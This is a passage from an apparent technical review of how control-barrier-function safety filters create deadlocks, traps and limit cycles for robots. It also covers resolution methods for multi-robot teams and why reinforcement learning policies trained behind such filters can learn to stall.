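The left side is the motion that the nominal controller would produce, and it must point directly against the filter's push. Neither the gain $\alpha$ nor the choice of $h$ for a given safe set affects where these points are. The gain sets how fast the robot approaches the boundary but does not affect the other rates in the linearized motion. Retuning $\alpha$ therefore cannot turn the trap at the flat face into a saddle.

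Mestres and colleagues also count the equilibria around a single bounded obstacle in the plane. If each one is either a saddle or asymptotically stable, meaning that it attracts every nearby state, there is one more saddle than stable points, so the total is odd. The disc has one saddle, and the block has two saddles and one stable point. A linear system in the plane with one input and an elliptical obstacle has exactly one undesired equilibrium, a saddle. With two inputs, the number and stability of the undesired equilibria depend on the nominal controller. Mestres and colleagues also give an example of a nonconvex obstacle that has a stable undesired equilibrium under every stabilizing nominal controller.

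### When a stopping point attracts

The best-known result on stability concerns a related program. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada study a controller that replaces the nominal action with a control Lyapunov function $V$, such as the squared distance to the goal. As in the cruise-control program of Ames, Xu and colleagues, only the performance requirement has slack. The program minimizes $\|u\|^2 + p\,w^2$, where $w$ is the slack in the rate at which $V$ must decrease.

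For a velocity-controlled robot and a convex $V$, the equilibria on the boundary are points where the gradients line up, $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ with $c \ge 0$. The paper proves that such a point is asymptotically stable if

$$H_V - c\,H_h \succ 0,$$

where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives and the symbol means that all eigenvalues are positive. This is the curvature comparison again. For the flat face, $H_h = 0$ and $H_V$ is the identity if $V = \tfrac12\|p\|^2$, so the condition holds. For the disc, $c = 2$ and the matrix is −3 times the identity.

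Even a linear system with one convex obstacle can have a stable stopping point. In one example, the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$, and $V = \tfrac12(6x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ penalizes sideways error six times as heavily as forward error. The system comes to rest at $(0, 4.5)$, on the far side of the disc from the origin, even when it starts as far away as $(4, 4)$. Adding either of two nonlinear drift terms to the dynamics produced the same stopping point.

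This example does not meet the condition. With $h = \tfrac12\|x - x_c\|^2 - \tfrac12 r^2$, where $x_c$ is the centre and $r$ the radius, the gradients give $c = 3$, and the matrix has 3 and −2 on its diagonal. The point is stable anyway. The entry 3 corresponds to the direction along the edge of the disc, where $V$ pulls the robot back, and −2 to the direction away from the disc, where the barrier condition already controls the motion. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary, and a designer who uses it to look for traps would miss this one.

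Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, extend the analysis to nonlinear control-affine systems with several barriers, where stability again depends on the geometry of $V$ and the barriers. They also point out that a stable equilibrium can lie arbitrarily close to the unsafe set, so the robot can stop where a small disturbance could cause a failure.

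Programs of this type can also stop a robot in the interior of the safe set, as Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, show for general control-affine systems. Take $\dot x = x + u$ with the goal at zero, no obstacle nearby, $V = \tfrac12x^2$ and a required rate of decrease equal to $V$. The state drifts away from the goal unless the input resists, and the program weighs this effort against slack. It settles at

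$$|x| = \sqrt{2/p},$$

or 0.2 for $p = 50$. A larger $p$ moves the resting point closer to the goal. A safety filter does not have this problem if its nominal controller already stabilizes the goal, because away from the obstacles the filter leaves that controller alone.

### Robots that circle or run away

Some filtered robots keep moving but never reach the goal. For systems in the plane with finitely many obstacles, Mestres and colleagues show that a linear $\alpha$ with a steep enough slope rules out limit cycles, closed paths that the system repeats forever. Every bounded trajectory then ends at the goal or at an undesired equilibrium.

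In three dimensions, a limit cycle can exist for every choice of $\alpha$. In one example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at $(2, 0, 0)$ and the goal is at the origin. Without the filter, the state approaches the goal at rate 1 along the first axis and at rate 6 perpendicular to it, while rotating around that axis at one radian per second. On the side of the ball facing away from the goal, the filter can cancel all of this motion except the rotation, so the state circles a ring of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface every 6.3 seconds.

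With these numbers the ring repels nearby states, so a real system would not stay on it for long. A state slightly closer to the tip of the ball than the ring is drifts to $(3, 0, 0)$ and stops there, while one slightly further back slides off the ball and reaches the goal.

A poorly chosen safe set can even make the state grow without bound. For example, suppose a point mass with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ is safe only if $x_2 \ge x_1 - 1$. The mass can rest at the origin, and with unlimited acceleration the barrier condition always has a solution. But a mass that starts at $x_1 = 2$ must move away at 1 m/s or more, and must go faster the further it gets, so no controller that respects the constraint can bring it back. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer inputs than states has some safe set of this kind. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, as it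 is around a finite obstacle, trajectories that start in any chosen bounded region stay bounded when $\alpha$ is linear and steep enough.

### Why some starting point must fail

No continuous feedback law that depends only on the current state can steer a robot around a bounded obstacle to a stable goal from every starting point. The saddle behind the disc is therefore not the result of a bad choice of barrier or policy.

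To see why, imagine a closed loop of robots around the obstacle, all following the same law and ignoring one another. Because the law is continuous (strictly, Lipschitz continuous), robots that start close together stay close together at any later time, so the loop stays closed. Each robot is safe, so the loop never crosses the obstacle. If every robot reached the goal, the whole loop would eventually fit inside a small circle around the goal, with the obstacle outside. But a closed loop moving in the plane cannot come off the obstacle without crossing it, just as a loop of string cannot come off a post unless someone cuts it or lifts it over the top. Therefore, at least one robot must fail to reach the goal.

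The same argument applies in three dimensions if the loop is replaced by a closed shell of starting points around the ball, since a loop can move past the ball without crossing it but a shell cannot.

The argument holds for any barrier gain and any memoryless learned policy whose output varies continuously with the state, as long as the filter's output is also continuous. It may not hold for a control law that switches abruptly, remembers which side it chose, changes with time or acts at random.

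The obstruction requires only that some starting points fail, and these can form a set as thin as the half-line behind the disc. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, call a single unstable equilibrium the best possible outcome when the safe set is not simply connected, meaning that it contains loops that cannot shrink to a point within the set. Topology does not require an attracting point like the one at the flat face. In the paper's simulations, adjusting the nominal controller and the filter together could remove such points.

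### Deadlock as a balance of forces

Other robots are obstacles too, and they have goals of their own. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, study velocity-controlled robots without input limits. Robot $i$ at position $p_i$ requests the velocity $k_i(q_i - p_i)$ towards its goal $q_i$, and solves its own quadratic program to keep a distance of at least $D_s$ from every other robot. In deadlock, the KKT conditions become

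$$k_i\,(q_i - p_i) + \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,(p_i - p_j) = 0, \qquad \lambda_{ij} \ge 0.$$

In a deadlock, the pull toward the goal balances the pushes from the neighbours. Only neighbours at a distance of exactly $D_s$ can push, so the deadlock lies on the boundary of the safe set, as it does with a single robot.

The simplest case is two robots that meet head-on, each with its goal beyond the other's starting point on the same line. Grover and colleagues prove that this pair always deadlocks, whatever the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$. At first both robots follow their nominal commands. Then the filter starts to slow one of them, usually before the other if their gains or distances to the goal differ. Once both constraints bind, the robots approach each other at equal speeds, and the gap $d$ obeys

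$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(d^2 - D_s^2\big) = -\gamma\,\big(d^2 - D_s^2\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the barrier gain. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and $D_s = 1$ metre, two robots 2 metres apart each move at 0.375 m/s, and three seconds later the gap is 1.07 metres. A more aggressive controller gains nothing at this stage. Since neither the requests nor the corrections have a sideways part, neither robot ever tries to go round.

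A slight misalignment breaks this deadlock. The position of one robot relative to the other must go round a disc of radius $D_s$, like the single robot in the first example. If both robots have gain $k$ and their goals are $L$ apart, a small misalignment grows at the rate $kL/D_s$. For $k = 0.5$ per second, $L = 6$ metres and $D_s = 1$ metre, this rate is again 3 per second.

Three robots can lock together much more firmly. Grover and colleagues place them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with equal gains and with each goal on the opposite side of the centre. The robots move inwards and stop in a smaller triangle with sides of length $D_s$. Each robot touches two neighbours, and its goal lies in a direction between them. A robot touching only one neighbour could still slide sideways, but here the second neighbour blocks that. Zero velocity remains the best choice even if the direction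 to the goal swings by almost 30 degrees either way, so small disturbances leave the robots stuck. All three could rotate together without coming any closer, but each robot's own program does not assume that the others will move out of the way.

Their experiments with small wheeled robots fit this difference. Two robots deadlocked only if their headings were perfectly aligned at the start. Sensor noise made that alignment hard to achieve, so the team had to place the pair in deadlock artificially. Three robots, however, did deadlock in the laboratory.

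### Acceleration control and larger teams

The proofs that the head-on pair and the triangle must end in deadlock assume velocity control, but the balance of forces does not depend on it. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) derives the same balance for robots with limited acceleration, using the square-root barrier function of Wang and colleagues. Deadlocked robots must now have zero velocity as well as zero input. Two deadlocked robots are again exactly $D_s$ apart, and the acceleration limits have no effect because zero input is well within them.

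The number of ways robots can deadlock rises steeply with the size of the team. Grover and colleagues describe a deadlock by listing which pairs of robots are exactly $D_s$ apart. Two robots have one possible pattern, and three robots have four, a triangle and three chains that each have a different robot in the middle. A computer search found 18 patterns for four robots.

For $N \ge 3$ robots, counting only rings and open chains gives a lower bound of

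$$\tfrac12 (N-1)! + \tfrac12 N! = \tfrac12 (N+1)(N-1)!,$$

or nearly two million patterns for ten robots. An upper bound is $2^{N(N-1)/2}$, the number of ways to choose which pairs touch.

These counts treat the robots as numbered, so swapping two robots in a chain usually gives a new pattern. They include patterns that a small disturbance would break up, and they don't measure how often a team would reach any given pattern. Because the counts grow with team size, Grover and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to teams of two and three.

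## Three approaches to deadlock

A deadlocked robot stays where it is until its control law changes or something pushes it. Designers can program the robots to detect the deadlock and drive out of it together. They can also change the filter's quadratic program to remove the deadlock, or keep the filter as it is and have a planner or a learned coordinator above it decide which robot goes first and on which side they pass.

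### Driving out of a deadlock

Under Grover and colleagues' definition, a robot can check for deadlock by comparing its nominal and executed actions. They also show that if two robots are in deadlock and the constraint between them binds for one, it binds for the other, so each robot can work out which neighbours are stuck with it.

Their resolution controller combines this contact geometry with feedback linearization, which chooses inputs that cancel the nonlinear terms and leave linear equations for the quantities of interest. The head-on pair shows how such a controller can work. Suppose each robot's goal lies 3 metres past the meeting point, the robots must stay 1 metre apart, and the nominal gain is 0.5 per second. In deadlock, each robot's nominal velocity is 1.75 m/s towards the other.

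1. **Detection.** The gap approaches 1 metre exponentially, so in theory the executed speed never reaches zero and the robots need a threshold. With a barrier gain of 1 per second and a threshold of 1 cm/s, they detect the deadlock 4.3 seconds after they were 2 metres apart. The gap is then 1.02 metres.

2. **Rotation.** Let $d$ be the gap, $e_r$ the unit vector from robot 2 to robot 1, and $e_\varphi$ the unit vector at right angles to it. The robots apply

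$$u_1 = \tfrac12\big(v\,e_r + d\,\omega\,e_\varphi\big), \qquad u_2 = -u_1.$$

The gap then changes at rate $v$, and the line between the robots turns at rate $\omega$. With $v = 0$ and $\omega = 1$ radian per second, the robots circle their midpoint at a constant gap. The barrier condition holds throughout, and the robots have swapped sides after 3.1 seconds.

3. **Release.** Each robot returns to its nominal controller. Its goal now lies directly ahead and the other robot is behind it. The gap grows as $6 - 4.98\,e^{-t/2}$, so the filter has nothing to correct and this pair cannot deadlock again.

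The same manoeuvre works for the triangle of three robots if all three turn around its centre. The robots don't need to communicate as long as they share a convention, such as always turning anticlockwise, and detect the deadlock at about the same time.

Grover and colleagues call their algorithm provably correct and demonstrate it on two and three robots, in simulation and on small Khepera-IV wheeled robots. Larger teams are harder because the number of contact patterns grows quickly, and a turn that frees robots arranged in a triangle may not free robots in a chain. If only part of a team is stuck, Grover and colleagues analyse that part as a separate deadlock and treat the other robots as free to move, but the free robots can still drive into the space that the stuck group needs to turn. The analysis leaves out livelock, in which robots keep moving without reaching their goals, because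 it did not occur in their simulations.

### Why a random push is not enough

A simpler remedy is to add a small perturbation to each robot's command, as Wang and colleagues did. This normally works for the head-on pair, since any sideways offset grows. Grover and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee the robots will stay out of deadlock.

In the triangle, for example, the filter returns zero unless the push turns the requested velocity by more than about 30 degrees. A stronger push opens a gap on one side, but the robots close it again when the push ends. They leave the triangle only if successive pushes happen to rotate it by somewhat more than 30 degrees in total, and pushes in random directions largely cancel. The robots may well get out eventually, but the designer cannot put a limit on how long that will take.

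The push should also enter the nominal action before the filter acts. A robot that adds it afterwards may push itself into its neighbour.

### Turning the goal function away from the trap

In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada try to stop the trap from forming. Their extended program turns the pull of the control Lyapunov function, here called $V_r$, when it is about to point straight into the obstacle:

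$$V(x, Q) = V_r(Qx).$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation matrix whose rate of rotation $\omega$ is an extra control input. If the level curves of $V_r$ are ellipses, rotating them changes the direction of steepest descent but leaves the minimum at the goal. Circular level curves would not work, because rotation leaves them unchanged.

The controller also needs a measure of how close the state is to a trap. For a velocity-controlled robot it is

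$$D = \tfrac12\,\|\nabla V\|^2\,\|\nabla h\|^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. $D$ is zero when they line up. The program then becomes

$$\min_{u,\,\omega,\,w}\ \|u\|^2 + q\,\|\omega\|^2 + p\,w^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \dot V + \gamma(V) \le w, \qquad \dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0, \qquad \dot h_D + \beta(h_D) \ge 0,$$

with $h_D = \sigma(h)\,(D - \varepsilon)$. The function $\sigma$ is positive near the obstacle and fades with distance, so close to the obstacle $D$ must stay above the small number $\varepsilon$.

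In their example, the original program brought the state to rest at $(0, 4.5)$, on the far side of a disc. Turning the ellipses by an angle $\vartheta$ gives $D = 142\,\sin^2 2\vartheta$ at that point. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a turn of less than one degree is enough to satisfy the third condition there. The balance point moves along the edge rather than vanishing at once, so the program has to keep turning $V$ to stop the state from settling on it. In simulation, every trajectory that Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada started behind the disc now reached the goal, both for the velocity-controlled robot and for two systems with nonlinear drift.

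By the theorem, no equilibrium remains on the boundary of the safe set if there is one convex barrier and the system's matrix $g$ has full rank. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that the theorem also assumes the program is feasible, so removing a deadlock could make the program infeasible instead. In addition, $\sigma$ must be zero around the goal, because $\nabla V$ and therefore $D$ vanish there, and the third condition would otherwise keep the state away.

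The extension also cannot remove the topological obstruction. The loop argument from the previous section still holds if every robot starts with the same $Q$, so some starting point must fail. With the disc, failure occurs, as before, when the robot starts exactly on the axis behind it. The problem is then mirror-symmetric, so the program never turns $V$ and $D$ stays at zero. The third condition therefore keeps the robot out of the zone where $\sigma$ is positive, and it stops in open space short of the disc, which the theorem does not rule out. This is still a large improvement on the original trap, which attracted far more starting points.

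### Switching the correction on near a conflict

The extra condition can make robots swerve long before there is any danger of deadlock. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, therefore combine it with detection. They note that Grover's theory covers at most three robots and aim for a method without that limit. Each of their $N$ robots computes a risk and a deadlock indicator,

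$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\big(-\dot h_{ij} - \alpha(h_{ij})\big) + \phi, \qquad \zeta_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t(R_i - c)}},$$

where $\phi$, $t$ and $c$ are constants. The indicator is close to zero when the other robots are far away and close to one in a crowd. It blends the original pull $V$ with the turned pull, and it multiplies the third condition for each neighbour.

In a simulation with four robots swapping places, the ordinary program stopped making progress after about 70 steps. The extended program and the adaptive version both brought the robots to their goals, and the adaptive version did so sooner. In simulations with up to 12 robots and ten trials per scenario, the adaptive version left the robots closer to their goals after 500 steps. Four real wheeled robots also swapped places around a fifth that stood still in the middle. These results support the claim that robots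 waste less effort on detours, but the claim that the trajectories are free of deadlock is harder to defend.

One difficulty is that the average in $R_i$ can hide a deadlock between two robots. Take $\alpha(h) = h$, a separation of 1 metre, and two robots at rest in contact. If they are alone, $R_i = \phi$. If ten other robots stand 10 metres away, $R_i$ falls to $\phi - 90$, although the two are just as stuck. A threshold low enough to detect this deadlock would also trigger for two isolated robots standing 9.5 metres apart. The proof takes a low $R_i$ as evidence that no barrier condition is active, which is wrong for the pair when the other ten robots are present.

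The third condition has the form $\zeta_i\,(\dots) \ge 0$. Because $\zeta_i$ is positive, multiplying by it does not change the inequality, so in exact arithmetic the condition is always fully in force. It switches off only when the computer rounds $\zeta_i$ to zero, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this. The smoother detours must come partly from this rounding and partly from the blended pull.

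The proof also considers only one neighbour at a time. Suppose three robots start at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the coordinate origin, each with its goal directly across the origin. Each robot's pull is 30 degrees from the direction to either neighbour, so $D$ is well above zero for every pair, as the theorem requires. But each robot's program is mirror-symmetric about the line to its goal and has a unique solution, so the solution has no sideways step and no turn of $V$. If their programs stay feasible, the robots drive inwards and stop. The theorem as stated is therefore false for three robots. Noise would break the symmetry and could start the turn that frees them, so the method may still work well in practice.

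When $D$ is exactly zero, the program can be infeasible. Zhang and colleagues then have the robot stand still and turn $V$ at a small constant rate until the program has a solution again.

### Removing the standstills in open space

Tan and Dimarogonas make a smaller change, without a rotation or a third condition. They split the input into $u = u_{\text{nom}} + u'$, where $u_{\text{nom}}$ already makes the Lyapunov function decrease fast enough, and use the quadratic program to choose only the correction $u'$. Away from obstacles, $u' = 0$ satisfies both conditions and minimizes the objective, so robots no longer stop in the interior of the safe set.

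In the earlier example $\dot x = x + u$, with $u_{\text{nom}} = -2x$, the state now reaches the goal exactly for any slack weight $p$. The modification also preserves safety and removes boundary equilibria at which the input has no effect on $h$.

It does not remove the boundary equilibria where the input affects $h$. In the same example, with a disc of radius 2 centred at $(0, 4)$, a robot can still stop at $(0, 6)$. Deadlocks between velocity-controlled robots are also of this kind, because each robot's velocity always affects the gap to a neighbour it touches. Tan and Dimarogonas state that their result does not guarantee reaching the goal from every starting point, and they suggest hybrid control or time-varying barriers to get closer to that guarantee.

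### Deciding in the cost who yields

In the crossing corridors that Rostomyan and colleagues study, nobody can drive round anybody. The robots must agree on an order, and the program gets one from a yielding matrix $Q$ with entries $q_{ij}$ (unrelated to the rotation above). The central computer minimizes the distance to the nominal accelerations, weighted by $\nu$, plus a coupling cost weighted by $1 - \nu$. For two robots, the coupling cost is, up to a constant,

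$$(q_{12} + q_{21})\,u_1 u_2 + u_m\,(q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2),$$

where $u_m < 0$ is the acceleration under full braking. If $q_{12} > q_{21}$, the second term rewards a larger acceleration for robot 1, so robot 2 yields.

They exclude deadlock under two conditions. Every nominal controller must request a positive acceleration when all robots are at rest, and some robot $k$ must have $q_{kj} > q_{jk}$ and $q_{kj} > 0$ for every other robot $j$. To see why this works, suppose that all robots are at rest and none accelerates. The barrier coefficient is proportional to speed and therefore zero, so the barrier drops out of the KKT condition for robot $k$. Unless robot $k$ is already at its maximum acceleration, what remains is

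$$\nu u_k \ge \nu u_{0k} - \frac{1-\nu}{2}\sum_{j \ne k}\Big[(q_{kj} + q_{jk})\,u_j + (q_{kj} - q_{jk})\,u_m\Big],$$

where $u_{0k}$ is its nominal acceleration. Every bracket is negative, so $u_k$ is positive. Robot $k$ accelerates after all, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument depends on the slack in the barrier condition, and the safety margin has to be larger to compensate for that slack. Avoiding deadlock this way therefore requires more space at the crossing.

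The definition of deadlock also covers only states in which no robot has cleared the crossing. Once robot $k$ has left, the remaining robots need a favoured robot among themselves. Suppose robot 1 outranks all the others, but robot 2 outranks robot 3, robot 3 outranks robot 4, and robot 4 outranks robot 2. The matrix meets the stated condition but gives no guarantee against deadlock after robot 1 has left. Ranking all the robots in a single order avoids this.

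Two simulated robots started at rest, both 30 metres from the crossing, and the matrix broke the tie. Swapping the two preferences reversed the order. Solving the program took 1.4 milliseconds on average. With $\nu = 0.9$, $q_{12} = 2$ and $q_{21} = 1$, the first commands work out to 3.0 and 2.9 m/s², so robot 2 gives way only near the crossing. With $\nu = 0.1$, $q_{12} = 0.1$ and $q_{21} = 0.05$, they are 3.0 and 0.8 m/s², so robot 2 holds back from the start. The program thus changes the nominal action even when there is no threat of collision, which an ordinary safety filter would not do. Rostomyan and colleagues present no simulations with more than two robots.

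### Leaving progress to a layer above the filter

A planner can choose a side of an obstacle and stick to it, which a continuous rule without memory cannot do. The flat-faced block described earlier trapped every robot in a wide wedge behind it. If a planner sends a robot at $(6, 0)$ to the waypoints $(4.5, 2.5)$ and $(1.5, 2.5)$ before the goal at the origin, the robot stays at least half a metre from the block. Its path is 8.8 metres long instead of 6, and the filter has little to correct. The choice between left and right jumps as the starting point crosses the axis, so the topological obstruction does not apply.

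The idea of detecting and resolving deadlocks is older than barrier functions. Grover and colleagues credit Jäger and Nebel (2001) with the first algorithm specifically for deadlocks among several mobile robots. It inserted waiting times into planned paths to avoid collisions and, when robots blocked each other, had their planners compute alternative paths until the deadlock was resolved. Predictive controllers can act earlier because they can detect an approaching standstill in the predicted motion.

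*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a barrier-function filter. The planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from a random path for the whole team and removes the noise in many small steps.

1. The network proposes a change to the paths.
2. The planner linearizes the barrier functions for walls, pairs of robots and shared tasks, by default at the first waypoint.
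3. A quadratic program finds the closest change that satisfies the resulting conditions, with slack variables in some versions.
4. The planner applies this change and moves on to the next step.

Once the path is planned, a filter with the same barriers checks the first movement before the robots execute it. In the decentralized version, each robot solves its own optimization problem using predictions of its neighbours' states, and exchanges one to three rounds of messages with them per step. An extra margin proportional to the prediction error protects against outdated predictions.

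Three methods address deadlock: constraints that start loose and tighten as the noise disappears, unequal responsibility for avoiding a collision, and barriers that require progress towards a waypoint. Ravish and colleagues report that these methods improve success rates in practice, that the planner violates fewer constraints than diffusion planners without barriers, and that the optimization problems take milliseconds to solve. The number of messages may matter more than the solving time. With 100 steps and three rounds of messages per step, one plan takes 300 rounds, or 1.5 seconds if each round takes 5 milliseconds.

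Unequal responsibility is easy to test on paper. Two robots approach a crossing in perpendicular lanes, each 3 metres away and requesting 2 m/s. They control their speed, must stay 1 metre apart, and use $h = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 1$ with a gain of 1 per second, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their distances to the crossing point. If robot $i$ has the share $\rho_i$, its condition is

$$2 s_i u_i \le \rho_i h.$$

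While both conditions bind, $s_i^2$ falls at the rate $\rho_i h$. With equal shares, both robots stop 0.71 metres from the crossing point, and robot 1 would need a head start of about 17 centimetres to get through. This deadlock is therefore much harder to break than the head-on one, and ordinary sensor noise will not break it. With shares of 55% and 45%, robot 1 passes after about 3.3 seconds, while robot 2 is still 1.3 metres from the crossing point.

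Unequal shares do not help the head-on pair. At contact, $h = 0$, so both allowances are zero however the robots divide them. Nothing makes either robot turn aside, so the planner has to choose a side.

A hard progress barrier can turn deadlock into infeasibility. If the barrier requires a robot to approach its waypoint at 0.2 m/s or more, but another robot blocks the lane and the safety condition requires a speed of zero, the program has no solution. Ravish and colleagues describe these devices as independent of their safety proof, but the proof assumes that the program is feasible or can use slack, and each added condition makes feasibility less likely.

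The clearest measurements of a learned coordinator operating above a safety filter come from traffic simulations by Xu and colleagues, in which trained policies decide who goes first. However, their throughput figures do not distinguish deadlock from ordinary waiting.

### Local rules, messages and fairness

Whether a local rule is enough depends largely on the space. In the open, two robots can turn around each other if they agree on a direction beforehand, but in a corridor too narrow for two, one must back out, possibly a long way. A rule that uses only the neighbours' positions cannot account for where the nearest passing place is, or whether a third robot is coming up behind. Grover and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Duhaut and co-authors that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the whole team's situation. A shared convention may be enough for small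 groups but is unlikely to be enough for a warehouse.

The methods assume very different amounts of information.

| Method | Information the controller uses | Robots in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution manoeuvre (Grover and colleagues) | positions of the other robots | 2 and 3, simulated and real |
| Deadlock indicator (Zhang and colleagues) | states and velocities of all other robots | up to 12 simulated, 4 real |
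| Yielding matrix (Rostomyan and colleagues) | all states, at a central computer | 2 simulated |
| Diffusion planner, decentralized (Ravish and colleagues) | neighbours' predicted states, with repeated messages | several, in simulated mazes |

Breaking the symmetry need not reduce safety, because the rotating pair keeps its gap constant and unequal shares still add up to the whole barrier condition. With fixed preferences, however, the same robot yields at every meeting, and at a busy crossing it might wait indefinitely while favoured robots keep arriving. To share the waiting more fairly, the robots could swap preferences after each meeting or favour whichever has waited longest. They would then have to communicate to agree on the record of past meetings, even where they can avoid collisions without communicating.

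A fair comparison would give every method the same robots, barrier functions and nominal controllers. The scenarios should include the head-on pair, the triangle, the perpendicular lanes, the flat-faced block and a corridor with a single passing place. They should cover teams of 2 to 50 robots and messages that arrive late or not at all. Starting positions must be random, because symmetric starts produce deadlocks that noise would break. For the same reason, the comparison needs a plain filter with realistic sensor noise as a baseline.

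The main result would be the share of runs in which every robot arrives within a time limit. The experimenters should also record relapses into deadlock, the smallest gap, the number of steps at which the optimization has no solution, computing time, and the longest wait of any robot. If the turning manoeuvre performed as well as the planner as teams grew, a local rule would be enough for open floors. The manoeuvre should fail first in the corridor. If the planner lost its advantage there when messages were lost, the case for using a planner to coordinate the robots would be much weaker.

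## How a policy trained behind a filter learns to stall

A deadlocked robot's policy still commands motion, so a coordinator or a different filter can get the robot moving, whereas a stalled robot's policy no longer commands any. Engineers often train a policy with the filter on to prevent crashes during training, but the policy then learns from the filtered motion instead of the motion it commanded.

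A policy trained behind a filter can learn to stall for several reasons. The filter may hold the robot in a deadlock that random exploration rarely escapes. It may turn many different requests into the same motion, so the policy gets no signal about which request is better. Or the designer may penalize triggering the filter so heavily that waiting yields more reward than crossing.

A policy can train behind a filter without learning to stall. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner can reach the best policy that respects the constraints if the filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. The proof extends to filtered training the convergence guarantees that learning algorithms have in idealized settings, but those guarantees may not hold for a neural network trained on limited data. In practice, Xu and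 colleagues' vehicles continued training with their filter on and still crossed the roundabout faster than human drivers.

### Deadlock during exploration

Reinforcement learning finds better behaviour by randomly varying the policy's actions. In the flat-faced block example described earlier, a robot that heads straight for its goal comes to rest in front of the face. To get free, it must pass the saddle on one of the rounded corners, 1.7 metres to the side.

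Suppose the policy acts every 0.1 seconds and adds independent sideways noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The pull towards the goal brings the robot back each time, so its sideways position varies with a standard deviation of only 11 centimetres. The saddle is about 15 standard deviations away, so the robot will almost never reach it. A steady sideways push of 2 m/s would have to last about 1.6 seconds, or 16 steps in a row, to free the robot.

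The policy therefore collects thousands of samples in which its actions make no difference. If the reward also includes a small penalty for effort or corrections, the policy can avoid it by no longer pushing against the block. Its nominal action then shrinks to zero, which turns the deadlock into a stall. A log recorded after training would show only the stall, so an engineer needs logs from during training to find the cause.

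Kushwaha and Biron warn that a hard filter can severely restrict exploration, especially if the safe set is small or conservative, and list this as an open problem. None of the studies discussed here isolates a deadlock as the cause of a stalled policy, so this explanation is based only on the geometry.

### Action aliasing

In the wall example from the first section, the filter caps the speed at 0.5 m/s when the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, so requests for 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s all lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

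It matters because of how many learning algorithms improve a policy. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks. The critic estimates $q(x,u)$, the discounted reward to expect after taking action $u$ in state $x$, and the actor is the policy itself. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ without randomness, training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u q(x,u)\big],$$

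which raises the critic's estimate. If the algorithm stores the requested action with the outcome of the filtered one, all requests that the filter maps to the same action have the same true value. Markgraf and colleagues prove that $q$ is then constant along the direction in which the filter corrects. A perfect critic has zero slope there, and the actor gets no reason to change that part of its request.

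This can keep a robot at a standstill. Suppose two robots meet nose to nose in a narrow corridor and one has to reverse to a passing place. The filter reduces every forward request to zero speed, so the critic assigns them all the same value, although reversing would be better. A policy that requests 1 m/s forward, with exploration noise of 0.3 m/s, tries reversing only about once in 2,300 steps. If it requested 0.3 m/s, it would try reversing in 16% of steps, but the critic provides no gradient toward smaller forward requests.

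Some algorithms build the filter into the policy and differentiate through it. If one constraint is active and $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary, the filtered action $u^*$ responds to the request as

$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}} = I - n n^\top.$$

This matrix removes any change along $n$. In the plane, it is zero at a corner where two constraints are active. Each robot in the deadlocked triangle described earlier is at such a corner. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a rank-deficient matrix of this kind loses information and can weaken the learning signal.

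How much this matters in practice depends on whether the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment or differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs for each method. They saw no convergence problems when the filter was part of the environment, but several runs failed to converge when they differentiated through it. They attribute the difference to the critic, because an imperfect critic retains some slope in directions where a perfect one would be flat, whereas the matrix above always removes the slope in those directions.

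Aliasing is therefore a weak explanation for stalling when the filter is part of the environment. It can just as easily produce a reckless policy, because an extreme request earns the same reward as a moderate one when the filter corrects both to the same action. A common remedy is to penalize the policy for each correction, which makes the reward depend on the request again but can also make waiting more rewarding than acting.

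### When waiting earns more than crossing

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r' = r - w\,\|u_{\text{nom}} - u^*\|^2.$$

The weight $w$ determines how much a correction costs. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal after 200 steps, and crossing a busy area on the way costs it a penalty $p$ at every step from 80 to 140. With a discount of 0.99, the value of crossing is

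$$10 \cdot 0.99^{200} - p\sum_{t=80}^{140} 0.99^t \approx 1.34 - 20.5\,p.$$

A robot that waits before the busy area earns zero. Crossing is worth 0.31 at a penalty of $p = 0.05$, so the robot should go, but −0.10 at $p = 0.07$, so it should wait indefinitely. The break-even penalty is about 0.065.

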